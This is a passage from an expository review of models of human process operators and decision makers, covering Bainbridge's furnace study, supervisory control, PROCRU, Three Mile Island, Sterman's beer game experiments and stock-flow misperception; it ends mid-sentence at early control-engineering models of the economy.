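This way of working was efficient, but it led to mistakes when a prediction was out of date. For example, a controller might plan to cut one furnace when another reached a certain stage. If a third furnace then stopped unexpectedly, the cut was no longer necessary, but a controller who hadn't repeated the prediction might make the cut anyway. Some experienced subjects were poor at keeping their predictions up to date. Others could work out what to do but had difficulty committing to it.

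Inexperienced controllers at first used only feedback, reacting to errors in power use, and slowly learned to take future events into account. They also reviewed the furnaces in alphabetical order, whereas experienced operators grouped furnaces at the same stage. Krendel and McRuer had described a similar progression in tracking, from reacting to errors to anticipating them. In the furnace task, the standard tracking model describes the beginners' behaviour best.

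The study is less informative about machinery that responds slowly, because the power supply responded to the controls at once. The controllers had to predict the furnaces' timetable instead. Bainbridge notes that her data therefore provide no evidence about mental models of systems with more complicated dynamics.

### Equations or routines

In her 1981 paper *Mathematical equations or processing routines?*, Bainbridge argued that models of cognitive processes should replace models based on engineering concepts. The furnace study contains much of the reasoning behind this view.

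A tracking model takes an error and gives the size of a response. In the furnace task, choosing the size of an action was only a small part of the work. The controllers spent most of their time identifying the furnaces' stages, predicting changes and deciding which furnace could spare some power, activities that the model's gain and delay don't describe.

What the controller looked at next depended on what they already had in mind, such as whether the review was up to date or whether they had chosen the next action. Two controllers could face identical displays and act differently because one remembered a prediction that the other had never made.

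Bainbridge also objected to treating an operator's knowledge of the process as a separate model that they consult when they need a forecast. In her view, the operator's routines contain much of this knowledge, because they reflect how the process works and what the operator can do to it. A modeller who leaves out the routines therefore leaves out part of what the operator knows.

She conceded that equations might suit choosing the size of an action. Her subjects usually stated the size without giving a reason, and Cooke and Beishon had found the same. This would fit an equation, but it would fit equally well with a stored table that pairs each plant state with a control setting. Cooke and Beishon both preferred the table.

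Her objection could mean that the equations predict badly, or that they predict well enough but don't explain anything. An equation based on the current error would be bad at predicting whether a controller acts, because it would predict a cut in both of the cases above. A modeller could fix this by using the predicted total for the half-hour instead. The new equation might do well most of the time, but it would still fail when a controller acted on an outdated prediction, because it uses the true forecast, which doesn't reflect what the controller has forgotten.

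Measures of control performance don't explain how operators think. They showed little difference between experienced operators and students, even though the protocols showed that newcomers think about the task quite differently. Bainbridge also cites a 1967 finding that, at least for simple tasks, controlling a process with an explicit model of it may be mathematically equivalent to controlling it without one. If so, records of inputs and outputs could not show which method a person was using.

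A model that predicts what controllers do without explaining how they do it can fail when conditions change. Suppose one controller at a steelworks calculates the effect of each action, another has memorised a table, and a model fits both equally well. If the steelworks then installs larger furnaces, the first controller can recalculate, but the second has to learn a new table. The model would have given no warning of this, so the explanation can matter even to an engineer who only wants to know whether the steelworks will stay within its limit.

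In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, Moray (1980) notes growing evidence that people who control complex systems make errors quite often but are very good at noticing and correcting them before they affect the system's output. Judging operators by results, or fitting a model only to the output, would therefore miss both the errors and the corrections.

Bainbridge didn't test whether routines predict better than equations. She built her scheme to fit the protocols, and her paper reports no test of it on other protocols. With enough routines and enough variables to switch between them, an analyst can describe almost any sequence of remarks after the event.

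### What operators don't say

Bainbridge warns that verbal protocols are incomplete and not necessarily reliable, and that her method has to assume that people's words reflect their thoughts without distortion. The gaps are systematic, because people stop mentioning decisions they have made so often that they have become habits.

Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, found that trained operators said little about their reasoning while starting up power stations. They seldom read out numbers and hardly mentioned planning. They mostly stated the plant's condition or what they were doing, and they seemed to know where to look without deciding to. They described their reasoning in detail only when something unfamiliar came up.

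Such moments were too rare in the power stations to study properly, so Rasmussen analysed in detail 40 protocols from electronics technicians looking for faults. When taking measurements was unpleasant or risky, the technicians thought carefully about how the equipment worked. Under normal workshop conditions, they moved rapidly from one measuring point to the next and judged each reading separately, even where some thought about the readings would have led them to the fault sooner. The same technicians could work by reasoning or by routine, and a researcher who had visited only the workshop would have seen mostly routine.

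Rasmussen concluded that verbal protocols from skilled plant operators are usually only an intermittent guide to what the operators are doing. This weakens Bainbridge's case a little. Operators don't tend to explain the size of a control action, so it may be a larger part of their work than its small share of their talk suggests. But her evidence that controllers missed changes on the displays comes from comparing when a change happened with when they mentioned it, not from their accounts of their own thinking.

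### Watching the automatic controller

By the 1970s, automatic controllers had taken over much of the routine adjustment in plants and aircraft. The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied the work left to people, which he called supervisory control. Moray's essay in *From Muscles to Music* (Borys and Wittenberg, 2003) lists the five roles Sheridan gave the supervisor: planning, programming the automatic system, monitoring it, intervening if it can't cope, and learning how it behaves. Only monitoring has to be more or less continuous.

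In his 1980 review, Moray found several well-developed models of manual control but no general theory of supervisory control. There was so little direct research on supervisory control that he had to extrapolate from laboratory studies of other tasks. He quotes Rasmussen on why this is risky. Laboratory subjects usually have little training and are given a definite goal and specific instructions, whereas plant operators are usually highly trained and must work out detailed goals from a vague overall aim. A describing function needs a known error, but plant operators partly decide for themselves what counts as an error.

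For monitoring, however, there was a mathematical model that worked in the laboratory. John Senders based it on the sampling theorem from communications engineering. If the fastest part of a signal has a frequency of $W$ cycles per second, an observer who wants to miss nothing has to look at it at least

$$f = 2W$$

times per second. Senders had people watch a group of instruments with randomly moving needles and report extreme readings. The theorem successfully predicted how they shared their looks among the instruments.

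The formula gives a limit on supervision that doesn't depend on how fast anyone can move a control. Suppose a supervisor watches ten dials whose readings fluctuate at up to 0.05 cycles per second. Each dial needs a look every ten seconds, so the supervisor has to check one dial per second, which is easy. If the plant ran ten times faster, the supervisor would have to check ten dials per second, which is more than human eyes can manage.

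The limit is less firm than this arithmetic suggests. When other researchers applied the model to a real cockpit, they had to assume that pilots looked considerably more often than the theorem requires, and they had no theoretical basis for their figures. They still predicted the instrument layout that the aircraft's designers had chosen. *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling* (1990), a chapter from a US National Research Council report, lists the conditions behind Senders's result. His observers were highly practised, the signals kept the same character, all the instruments were equally important, and nobody had to act on what they saw. The model's predictions get worse when consequences matter or an emergency makes one instrument more important than the rest.

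A supervisor may also need to look less often because the parts of a real plant affect one another, so one reading often gives information about several others. Moray thinks experienced operators learn these connections and can therefore follow a plant by watching only some of its variables. He also cites his experiments with Bonnie Muir, in which people monitored an automatic system less as they came to trust it. How often a supervisor looks thus depends on the system's past reliability as well as its speed.

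Automation also does not always reduce a supervisor's work, because a supervisor who gets advice from a machine has to decide whether to follow it. Moray cites a result by the systems theorist Roger Conant that filtering information takes as much processing as transmitting it, so the supervisor may save little effort.

People usually supervise slow processes. Moray also suggests that this may be because designers realised humans can't control fast ones, and so either slowed the process down or gave the fast part to a machine. If he is right, the studies of plant operators drew on a biased sample of processes. They show how people cope with processes designed to suit them, and are weaker evidence about processes that weren't, such as epidemics or financial panics.

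### The modellers' reply

Engineers in the tracking tradition could answer many of Bainbridge's points, because they had gone well beyond a gain and a delay. Their optimal control model contains a model of how the operator works out what the process is doing. Its central step, in its simplest form, is

$$\hat{x} = x_p + G\,(y - x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is what the operator expects, $y$ is what the instrument shows and $\hat{x}$ is what the operator then believes. $G$ lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the reading is more reliable than the expectation. Suppose a pilot expects to be at 1,020 feet and reads 980 feet on the altimeter. If $G$ is 0.25, the pilot will believe the height is 1,010 feet. While looking elsewhere, the pilot relies on the expectation alone and becomes less certain of the height.

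This estimate is quite close to the "mental picture" that Bainbridge's controllers kept between looks. It can also become outdated, but an ideal estimator always allows for its own uncertainty, while a forgetful controller doesn't. The engineers then kept the estimator but replaced continuous control with a decision, producing models of how people monitor instruments and detect failures. For example, readings that keep differing from expectation in the same direction can indicate a failure.

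The most ambitious of these models was PROCRU, short for Procedure-Oriented Crew Model. Its builders wanted to know how changes in procedures or equipment would affect the safety of airliners coming in to land. It simulates the aircraft, the landing aids, the air traffic controller and a crew of three. Of the crew, it models only the pilot who is flying and the pilot who is not flying in detail.

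Each of these two simulated pilots has an estimator and a set of procedures, such as following a checklist or keeping the aircraft on its path. For each procedure, the modeller specifies a condition that must hold before the pilot can begin, a formula for the expected gain from doing it now, and instructions for carrying it out. If the procedure has separate steps, the modeller also specifies how long they take. When several procedures are possible at once, the pilot does the one with the highest expected gain.

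The conditions depend on what the pilot believes rather than on the aircraft's actual state. If a pilot has to make a call at 1,000 feet and believes the aircraft is at 1,010 when it is at 990, the call comes late, even though nobody programmed the pilot to be late. An analyst can change the instruments, procedures or disturbances, and the simulation will produce a new sequence of actions.

PROCRU thus addresses the complaint that control theory can't determine what an operator does next. It treats steering as one activity among several, so its designers didn't have to claim that a whole landing is a tracking task. When steering is the only task, the simulated pilot reduces to a steering model that researchers can test separately.

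Someone could probably build a similar model of the furnace task, with one procedure for reviewing the furnaces when power use is acceptable and another for looking for a compensating change when it isn't. But the obvious source for these procedures is Bainbridge's protocols. Control theory would provide the estimator and the rule for choosing between procedures, while most of the content would come from observing the operators, which would leave the two sides with little to disagree about.

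### How far anyone tested the models

The National Research Council's reviewers wrote that researchers had extensively validated two models of manual control, the quasi-linear model and the optimal control model. But they also listed areas where both models still needed work, including highly automated systems, systems that respond slowly and operators who are not fully trained. The first two describe much of the process industry.

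Their main reservation about PROCRU was that nobody had validated the complete model by experiment, although researchers had tested its estimator many times, along with some of its single-task models. The National Academies chapter points out that valid parts don't guarantee a valid whole. For example, experimenters may measure how accurately pilots steer with nothing else to do, and how quickly they complete a checklist without having to steer. Neither measurement shows how much worse pilots steer while completing the checklist.

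The Human Operator Simulator, a rival to PROCRU, had a similar record. It builds a task from small actions, such as looking at a display, remembering a value or reaching for a switch, and uses data from hundreds of earlier studies to calculate how long each action takes. It reproduced the results of the experiments that had supplied its data and gave acceptable results for some other carefully controlled experiments. Its developers also used it to simulate operators in naval helicopters and patrol aircraft, and these simulations identified actual problems. However, simulations of systems this complex had rarely been compared numerically with real performance.

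The reviewers concluded that none of the comprehensive models had passed a full traditional validation, and that none dealt effectively with operators' thinking or their freedom to choose how to work. They expected models like PROCRU to do best where the work is highly structured and the goals are clear. Landing an airliner fits that description, and processing a standard application in a government office might, but many other decisions in that office do not.

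A NATO catalogue reviewed more than fifty models and modelling tools. But William Rouse and William Cody, writing in the volume edited by McMillan and colleagues, observed that designers showed little interest in them. The aerospace designers they had studied preferred to ask a colleague. This also limits the evidence, because a model that few people use has few chances to fail in practice.

### Two question marks

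The Delft engineer René van Paassen reaches much the same conclusion in *From Muscles to Music*, thirteen years after the National Research Council. He says modellers have been most successful with skill-based behaviour. Models of rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour exist, but they are less general because the modeller has to supply a lot of knowledge about the particular plant.

Van Paassen takes some of his terms from a 1990 paper by Henk Stassen, Gunnar Johannsen and Neville Moray. They call an operator's knowledge of the surroundings the "internal representation", and modellers often express that knowledge as an "internal model". Van Paassen objects that this places all the thinking inside the operator's head. People also think with the help of things around them, such as an abacus when calculating. If an operator works from notes and marked dials, a model of that operator would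 have to include them.

The chart from TU Delft shows the same gap, with two question marks beside knowledge. The obvious candidates to fill it are models from artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, which go back to work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in the 1950s. Such a model typically has a working memory, which contains what the person currently believes and wants, and a long-term memory of if-then rules. The program finds a rule whose "if" part matches the working memory, carries out the "then" part, and repeats this until it has a solution.

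These models can represent reasoning that a tracking model can't. A rule may set a new goal, and the program can then work backwards from it. Researchers have used these models to account for much of what people do when solving school arithmetic and college physics problems.

An engineer can use the crossover relation for tracking to predict how a trained person will control an aircraft that nobody has built yet. But knowledge-based models of reasoning seldom give numerical predictions, according to the National Research Council's reviewers. These models mostly summarise how people behaved in the past, and the modeller then assumes that people will use the same knowledge and rules in a new system. This assumption is shaky because experts rely mainly on knowledge of their particular field. The reviewers suspected that there may be a logical limit to how far such models can generalise.

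The models are also hard to test. Their supporters argued convincingly that the usual statistical tests are unsuitable, but didn't say what should replace them. The reviewers feared that acceptance of a model would then depend on researchers' opinions instead of formal validation.

A later model, which Erik Hollnagel published in 1993 and the same Delft teaching material includes, comes closer to addressing how people change their way of working. In it, a person's choice of action depends on their "control mode", which in turn depends on how much time they think they have, how many goals they are pursuing and how their last action turned out. A person who feels short of time may stop planning and do whatever the situation suggests. The model allows for such changes, but the modeller still has to supply the plans and knowledge that the person draws on.

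Bainbridge thought Rasmussen's models left out how operators build up an overview, look for the information they need and think ahead. In her view, the models described a technician repairing a faulty device better than an operator whose plant keeps changing. Her criticism is a reason not to treat his three levels as a complete account of operators' thinking, even if they remain useful for sorting the models.

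Psychologists have kept studying the subject since then. Bainbridge and Dorneich (2010), in *Processes Underlying Human Performance*, say that a chapter on pilots' performance might once have concentrated on the control processes in flying, but theirs is almost entirely about cognition. They argue that a few general principles underlie a great deal of detail and that context is essential for understanding behaviour. These principles may help a designer, but they aren't a model that predicts what a particular crew will do. The cognitive models have filled part of this gap for well-studied tasks, but modellers still have to start largely afresh with each new task.

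### When no procedure fits

Rasmussen's 1976 paper describes the kind of failure that occurred at Three Mile Island three years later. He wrote that in process plants the question is usually whether operators under real working conditions will do what an unusual situation demands, not whether they are able to.

He explained this with a diagram of the steps between noticing a signal and acting on it. A novice has to observe the plant, identify its condition, consider the consequences, choose a goal, select a task and plan the actions. Skilled operators skip most of these steps, and a familiar signal may lead them straight to an action. These shortcuts let them handle far more information than they could by conscious reasoning. But they start to reason consciously only if they notice something ambiguous or unexpected, which they may not do during a rare fault that looks like a common one.

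At Three Mile Island a relief valve had stuck open, and the reactor was losing water while the level in the pressurizer rose. The operator took the high level as a sign of too much water and had a rule for that situation, and the crew cut back the emergency water supply. A tracking model with the pressurizer level as its error would have predicted this, as would a version of PROCRU that contained the operators' procedure. Both models might have fitted the crew's actions well while those actions were making the accident worse.

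The other operator recalled searching for a procedure that nobody had written, and that search is harder to model. To make progress, the crew had to stop asking how to bring the level down and ask what could make it rise while the reactor was losing water. A failure-detection model can represent the crew discovering that the readings don't fit, but it can represent the diagnosis only if the modeller has already listed a stuck valve as a possible fault.

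Once the crew understood the leak, the pressurizer level was no longer the error they needed to correct. A tracking model can't represent that change, because the experimenter decides what the error is before the person starts the task.

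## Experiments on decisions in simulated systems with delays

In a management game, the rules fix the goal and the costs, so players don't have to work out which error to correct, as the crew at Three Mile Island did. Players still have to think about what to do, and they have minutes to decide rather than the tenths of a second in a tracking task. If a simple feedback rule predicts their decisions, a model of the same form as the tracking model can also apply to work that needs thought.

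The best-known experiment of this kind uses the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed to teach management students. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) fitted a feedback rule to the orders of 44 players. The working paper appeared in the journal *Management Science* two years later.

### The beer game

Four players run a chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the next player down the chain and order more from the next player up, except the factory, which schedules its own production. Beer arrives three or four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out.

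A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar. Each player puts a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost wins it. The players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each inventory and 4 cases a week moving down the chain. In week 5 customer orders rise to 8 cases a week and stay there, and nothing else disturbs the system. Sterman told the players that the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, to keep them from running down their stock as the end approached.

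He collected 48 games over four years, with students and business executives as players. The players kept their records by hand, and he discarded every game with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11. Games in which players ran up the highest costs were slightly more likely to contain such errors, so the results from the remaining games overstate the players' performance a little.

The average team still spent $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. The game is too complicated for anyone to calculate the best possible play. Sterman therefore simulated his own ordering rule with many settings, using only information the players had, and took the lowest cost as the benchmark, though perfect play might cost less.

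In every game, orders and inventories swung up and down, with an average period of 21 weeks. Players first ran out of beer and then had far too much. The swings also grew along the chain toward the factory. Customers never ordered more than 8 cases a week, but the factory's orders reached an average peak of 32.

### A rule with four settings

Sterman proposed that players start from the orders they expect to receive and then adjust for the state of their stock:

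$$O_t = \max\bigl(0,\; F_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\,SL_t)\bigr)$$

Here $O_t$ is the order in week $t$, and $F_t$ is the player's forecast of incoming orders, updated from past weeks. $S_t$ is the inventory minus any backlog (beer owed to the customer), and $SL_t$ is the supply line (beer ordered but not yet received). $S'$ is the target, and $\alpha$ is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week. The "max" keeps orders from being negative. The four settings are $\alpha$, $\beta$, $S'$ and the speed at which the forecast changes.

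The setting $\beta$ is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. A player with $\beta = 1$ counts a case on order as much as a case in the storeroom, while a player with $\beta = 0$ ignores an order until the beer arrives. Sterman compares this to a hungry person in a restaurant who orders another dinner every time the waiter walks past, because no food has come yet.

Most of this also appears in tracking. An inventory is a rate process because it adds up the difference between deliveries and sales, and the player responds in proportion to the error. The forecast is an addition that lets the player replace expected sales before a gap appears.

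On average, the rule accounted for 71 percent of the variation in a player's orders, and it accounted for less than half in only six of the 44 cases. The average $\beta$ was 0.34, and only five players took more than two-thirds of the supply line into account. The average $\alpha$ was 0.26. The best value of both was 1 in the benchmark simulation. A player who counts everything on order can safely try to close the whole gap at once.

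### A few weeks at the factory

The factory player on a team called Grizzly had a fitted $\alpha$ of 0.65, a $\beta$ of 0 and a target of 9 cases. The table applies these settings to a simpler situation than the player faced. The distributor orders 8 cases every week, the player forecasts this correctly, and beer arrives exactly three weeks after the order. In week 1 the factory has a backlog of 11 cases, so it is 20 short of its target. The last two columns show a second player who also tries to close 65 percent of the gap each week, but first subtracts any extra beer already on order. Orders are in whole cases, and negative stock is a backlog.

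| Week | Stock, pipeline ignored | Order | Stock, pipeline counted | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11 | 21 | −11 | 21 |
| 2 | −11 | 21 | −11 | 13 |
| 3 | −11 | 21 | −11 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 28 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 33 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 8 | 29 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 | 21 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 13 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 11 | 5 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| 12 | −3 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| 13 | −6 | 18 | 9 | 8 |

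The first player sees the same gap of 20 cases three weeks running and orders 13 extra cases each time, 39 in total. When the beer arrives, the player stops ordering, which leaves no more beer on the way and causes the next shortage. If the calculation continues, the stock swings indefinitely between a backlog of five or six cases and a surplus of about 25. The second player is back on target in week 7.

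With a three-week delay, the swings die away only if a player who ignores the pipeline tries to close less than about 62 percent of the gap each week, so 65 percent is slightly too much. With a four-week delay, the limit is about 44 percent. Most of Sterman's players were well below that, and a single such player with a steady supplier would eventually have settled down. But swings that die away slowly are still expensive. In the game, the delays also grew whenever a supplier ran out, and each player's excess orders disturbed the next player up the chain.

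In the real game, Grizzly's distributor raised its orders from 4 to 20 cases a week, and the factory raised its own from 4 to 50. The factory later had 69 cases in stock when the distributor was ordering about 5 a week. The factory player on a team called Suds took the whole supply line into account and corrected 35 percent of the gap. Suds's distributor ordered more erratically than Grizzly's, and its orders reached 50, but the factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's.

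### Same form, different delay

These players made deliberate decisions about quantities, with written records in front of them, yet a single equation predicted most of what they ordered. In an earlier experiment by Sterman, each player made investment decisions alone for a simulated economy, and a version of the same rule explained 85 percent of the variation on average. The two tasks have little in common except their structure, so the experiments are strong evidence that a proportional response to a gap is not limited to manual control.

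The fit is weaker over a whole game. Sterman based each weekly prediction on the player's real inventory, so mistakes in one prediction did not affect the next. When he used the fitted rules to simulate entire games, the simulated costs were about right on average but accounted for only 40 percent of the variation in real costs. A model may therefore be good at predicting a manager's next order but much worse at predicting the year's results.

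Most of Sterman's players also lacked the adaptation that produces the crossover relation. They responded in proportion to the gap, but few adjusted to the delay.

None of the numbers from tracking apply to the beer game, because its delay comes from shipping and order handling. If the first player in the table could decide instantly, the orders would be the same. Beer game players work under some time pressure, but people in the investment experiment had as long as they liked, and they also failed to allow for actions that had not yet taken effect. Thinking faster would have helped them only if they had used the extra time to count what was on order.

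Few players realized this. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch the customers' orders. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed, and some refused to believe the real figures. Many said they needed better forecasts, but both players in the table have a perfect forecast and only one avoids the swings.

In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, 2002), participants recorded the reasons for their decisions. These reasons showed that they were aware of what made the task complex, but they still could not cope with it effectively under either of two feedback formats. This complicates the idea that people simply overlook such features.

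### Late reports and faster clocks

Delay can enter a system in several places. In one family of simulations, the participant plays a fire chief who learns about fires from a spotter plane and sends out firefighting units, which report back. The psychologists Berndt Brehmer and R. Allard studied feedback delays in such tasks. They pointed out in 1991 that the decisions depend on one another and that the situation also changes by itself, as when the wind shifts.

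A unit may set off late, it may need a long time to put the fire out, or its report may be late. In each case the chief sees no result yet, but the right response differs. If only the report is late, the fire may already be out, and a second unit would be wasted. If the unit is slow, the fire may still be spreading, and the chief may need to send help at once. A describing function combines all these delays into one number, which is enough to calculate whether a loop is stable but not to decide whether to send a second unit.

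The delay also matters less if the chief lets the units act on what they see, as the boat crews did at the lake. Players in the beer game can't delegate in this way, because each already makes the only decision at their own stage.

Speed does matter when the system keeps changing while people decide. *Testing Dynamic Decision Making Under Real-Time Pressure* describes a scuba-diving simulator in which people make decisions continuously during the dive. It reports that a faster game significantly affected performance, as did delays in the diver's information or in the effects of the controls. The difference between games with and without delays shrank with practice. A supervisor could both be too slow for the process and misjudge its delays, and solving one problem would not solve the other.

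Researchers disagree about how much practice helps. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) write in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* that learning in such systems is often slow and weak, even with repeated trials, unlimited time and rewards for good performance. The experiments they cite include one reported in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995).

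### A department store with no delays

When people fail to control a system with delays and several players, there are many possible reasons. Cronin and colleagues removed nearly all of them by using a task with nothing to control and no delay to allow for. They gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. The students had about ten minutes to answer four questions.

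Almost all the students could say when the most people entered and when the most left. Only 44 percent could say when the most people were in the store, and 31 percent when the fewest were. No calculation is necessary. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross, in minute 13. But 29 percent chose minute 8, when the store was filling fastest.

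Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic. People assume that a stock, such as the number of people in a store, has the same pattern over time as the flow into it. In another experiment, the researchers asked 282 students to draw the number of people in the store from simple graphs of the flows. About 46 percent drew the wrong shape, and 71 percent of the wrong drawings had the same shape as the inflow or the net flow.

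The researchers then tried to eliminate the error by cutting the graph to 12 minutes and replacing it with bars, a table or a written description. None of these changes clearly improved the answers about the stock. Changing the store to a bathtub didn't help noticeably either, though with only 13 to 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

Students improved only slowly when they had a reason to try harder. The researchers told 32 undergraduates that they could leave once all their answers were right, or else after an hour. After each attempt, the students learned which answers were wrong. On the first try, 16 percent knew when the store was fullest, which was no better than a group without this incentive. By the sixth try, 81 percent knew, and the rest never answered correctly within the hour.

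In the simplest version, ten people enter an empty store every minute and five leave. Nearly half of 37 students answered wrongly when asked how many people are in the store after each minute, and most of those who did wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

A supply line is also a stock, since orders add to it and deliveries reduce it, so people who have trouble with the store task could easily misjudge the supply line in the beer game. Cronin and colleagues did not test whether the same people make both mistakes. Reading a graph is also different from controlling a system. Someone who fails the bathtub question can still fill a bathtub, because they can watch the water and turn off the tap. The misunderstanding should do the most harm where nobody can see the stock, or where actions take weeks to affect it.

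### Practice and remembered cases

People usually play the beer game only once. Martin, Gonzalez and Lebiere, in *Learning to Make Decisions in Dynamic Environments*, argue that players do badly mainly because they have had so little practice. The researchers had students play it 20 times, so each student made 1,040 ordering decisions instead of the usual few dozen. Each student played the distributor, and a computer played the other three roles by passing on whatever orders it received.

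Martin and colleagues analysed the results of 11 students, who produced the familiar swings in their first game. No other person in the chain could have caused them, which supports Sterman's view that players create the swings themselves. Costs then fell until about the ninth game, and by the twentieth the students had mostly stopped the swings.

The students improved partly because customers' orders rose in week 5 of every game, so they learned to stock up beforehand, much as people tracking a repeating target learn to act without waiting for errors. But they also learned to recover from a shortage without ordering too much, which would be useful with other patterns of demand. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified game removed the uncertainty that other players create, so the remaining difficulty in the standard game could come from that uncertainty as well as from the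 delays.

Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003), in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*, explain the learning without a feedback equation. In their account, people store the situations they have met, the decisions they made and how useful those decisions were. When a new situation resembles an old one, they reuse the old decision and adapt it. At first they have few cases to draw on and depend on rough rules.

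Martin and colleagues turned this into a computer model of the beer game. Each week the program projects the latest change in stock one week ahead and searches its memory for a similar state. If it finds one, it bases its order on the demand from that case, adjusted by the changes that led to that state. Otherwise it orders what the customer has just ordered, corrected for recent changes in stock. Over 20 games, the model's average costs followed the students' closely, with a squared correlation of 0.875.

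That figure is weaker support than it seems, because many models of learning would produce costs that fall quickly and then level off. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on the weekly pattern of inventory. The model's inventory followed a pattern similar to the students', but it swung more in the first game and tended to run short.

Stored cases and Sterman's rule may predict nearly the same orders for a beginner. Their predictions should differ when the game changes after a player has practiced. If shipping suddenly takes six weeks, a player who has learned to count what is on order can keep doing so, while one who relies on stored cases has only cases from the faster system. Martin and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that some of the learning carries over to new conditions.

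Remembered cases could also explain why people sometimes control a system better than they can describe it. Martin and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent for this gap. In the instance-based account, a player can describe each remembered case but can't observe how one is selected. The sketches that Sterman collected may therefore show how players explained the game to themselves, but not what determined their orders. They are better evidence that players would look for a remedy in the wrong place than of how players chose their orders.

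### How a wrong model can fit well

Suppose a player who has never thought about proportions orders 20 cases whenever stock is below target and nothing otherwise. If the stock is spread evenly above and below the target, the best straight line through these orders explains 75 percent of their variation, slightly more than the 71 percent that Sterman's rule explained on average. With three sizes of order (large, medium and none), each used a third of the time, a straight line would explain 89 percent.

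A linear model can therefore fit a player's orders well even if the player follows two or three if-then rules. Under both the rules and the linear model, orders rise as stock falls, and in noisy data this shared trend accounts for most of the fit. Bainbridge raised the same objection in the case of plant operators.

Psychologists had met the problem in research on expert judgement, where linear formulas often reproduce an expert's ratings from a few facts about each case. Paul Hoffman argued in 1960 that such a formula can match the judgements without describing the reasoning behind them. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that linear formulas can work well even with crude weights. For example, suppose an expert gives one fact twice the weight of another, and the two facts have a correlation of 0.6. A formula that weights them equally will still correlate at 0.99 with the expert's ratings, even though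 its weights are wrong.

This matters for $\beta$, the parameter on which Sterman's diagnosis rests. A low value fits someone who forgets the beer on order, but it would also fit someone who remembers it and doubts that the supplier will deliver. The first player needs a running total of outstanding orders, while the second needs a reliable supplier. The investment experiment strengthens Sterman's case for a misperception, because people made the same error there with no other players to distrust.

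The fitted rules also did about 5 percent better than the players they described. Sterman attributes this to the rules' consistency, since the players changed their orders from week to week in ways that only added noise. Studies of expert judgement have found improvements of about the same size. A company could benefit from replacing a manager with a formula fitted to that manager's decisions, even if the formula does not accurately describe how the manager thinks.

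Such a formula may predict the effect of a delay well enough as long as conditions stay the same. But for a player who orders either 20 cases or nothing, or for the lake managers with only two orders, a formula fitted to a calm year would overstate the response in a crisis. To learn what a person would do in a crisis, an analyst has to test the formula on conditions that were not used to fit it. Sterman's fitted values don't provide that test, because they come from the same games they describe.

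### From four players to a firm

Most people in these experiments were new to the task, and the beer game took 90 minutes including the explanation. The players could not change the rules, find another supplier or pay for faster delivery. Above all, unlike people in an organisation, they could not hold a meeting, and nobody had the job of checking their orders.

Real firms can do all of this, and some of it would remove the error directly. A purchasing system that subtracts outstanding orders before it suggests a new one has a $\beta$ of 1, even if the staff understand accumulation poorly. Sterman himself finds it implausible that individual managers forget what they have on order.

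Sterman thinks the mistake can still occur between firms. If office rents rise, ten developers may each start a building. Each may know its own plans exactly, but rents depend on the total supply line of all ten, which no single developer can see. He points out that commercial construction and farm commodities, which are especially prone to boom and bust, combine long delays with poor knowledge of other people's plans. Everyone in such a market could be competent, and the market as a whole could still behave like the Grizzly factory.

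Sterman's evidence that this happens is suggestive. Between 1947 and 1987, American production of materials varied around its trend by about 10 percent and production of consumer goods by about 6 percent, so the swings were larger nearer the start of the supply chain, as in the game. But other causes could produce the same pattern, and Sterman says researchers need to study how individual firms make decisions and what they know about the supply line.

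## Records of central banks, budgets and public opinion

Unlike Sterman's players, a central bank has staff and published statistics, and its officials have decided on an interest rate several times a year for decades. Legislatures pass budgets every year, and pollsters have asked the public the same questions for decades. These records let researchers test whether a whole institution behaves like a delayed linear regulator.

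### Engineers turn to the economy

Arnold Tustin, who had introduced the describing function to model wartime gunners, was among the first to apply engineers' tools to the economy. In *The mechanism of economic systems*, Tustin (1953) approached economic stabilisation "from the point of view of control-system engineering", as his subtitle put it. He borrowed the idea of feedback and the method of breaking a fluctuation down into waves of different frequencies. When he studied gunners, Tustin knew how the gun behaved and wanted to learn how the person did, but nobody knew very well how an economy behaved.

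*Arnold Tustin's The Mechanism of Economic Systems* (Leeson, 2010) reprints the economist Bill Phillips's review of Tustin's book. Phillips saw formal similarities between stabilising an economy and designing an automatic controller. But he noted that engineers can usually describe each component of a control system fairly accurately with a differential equation, while economists could hardly claim to do the same for consumers or investors.

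Herbert Simon had already applied the tools to something smaller, a factory that makes a single product. *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control* (Simon, 1952) treats the factory as a servomechanism, a device that uses feedback to make its output follow a command. Production responds to the gap between desired and actual stock, much as in the beer game. Simon also borrowed an engineering technique, the Laplace transform, which turns differential equations into algebra, to study whether such a factory would become stable. He added a cost criterion for comparing decision rules, because a manager cares about the expense of a correction as well as its accuracy.

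Phillips had been an electrical engineer before he became an economist. In 1949 he demonstrated a seven-foot model of the national economy at the London School of Economics, with coloured water in place of money. In articles of 1954 and 1957 he applied three standard kinds of engineering correction to government policy:

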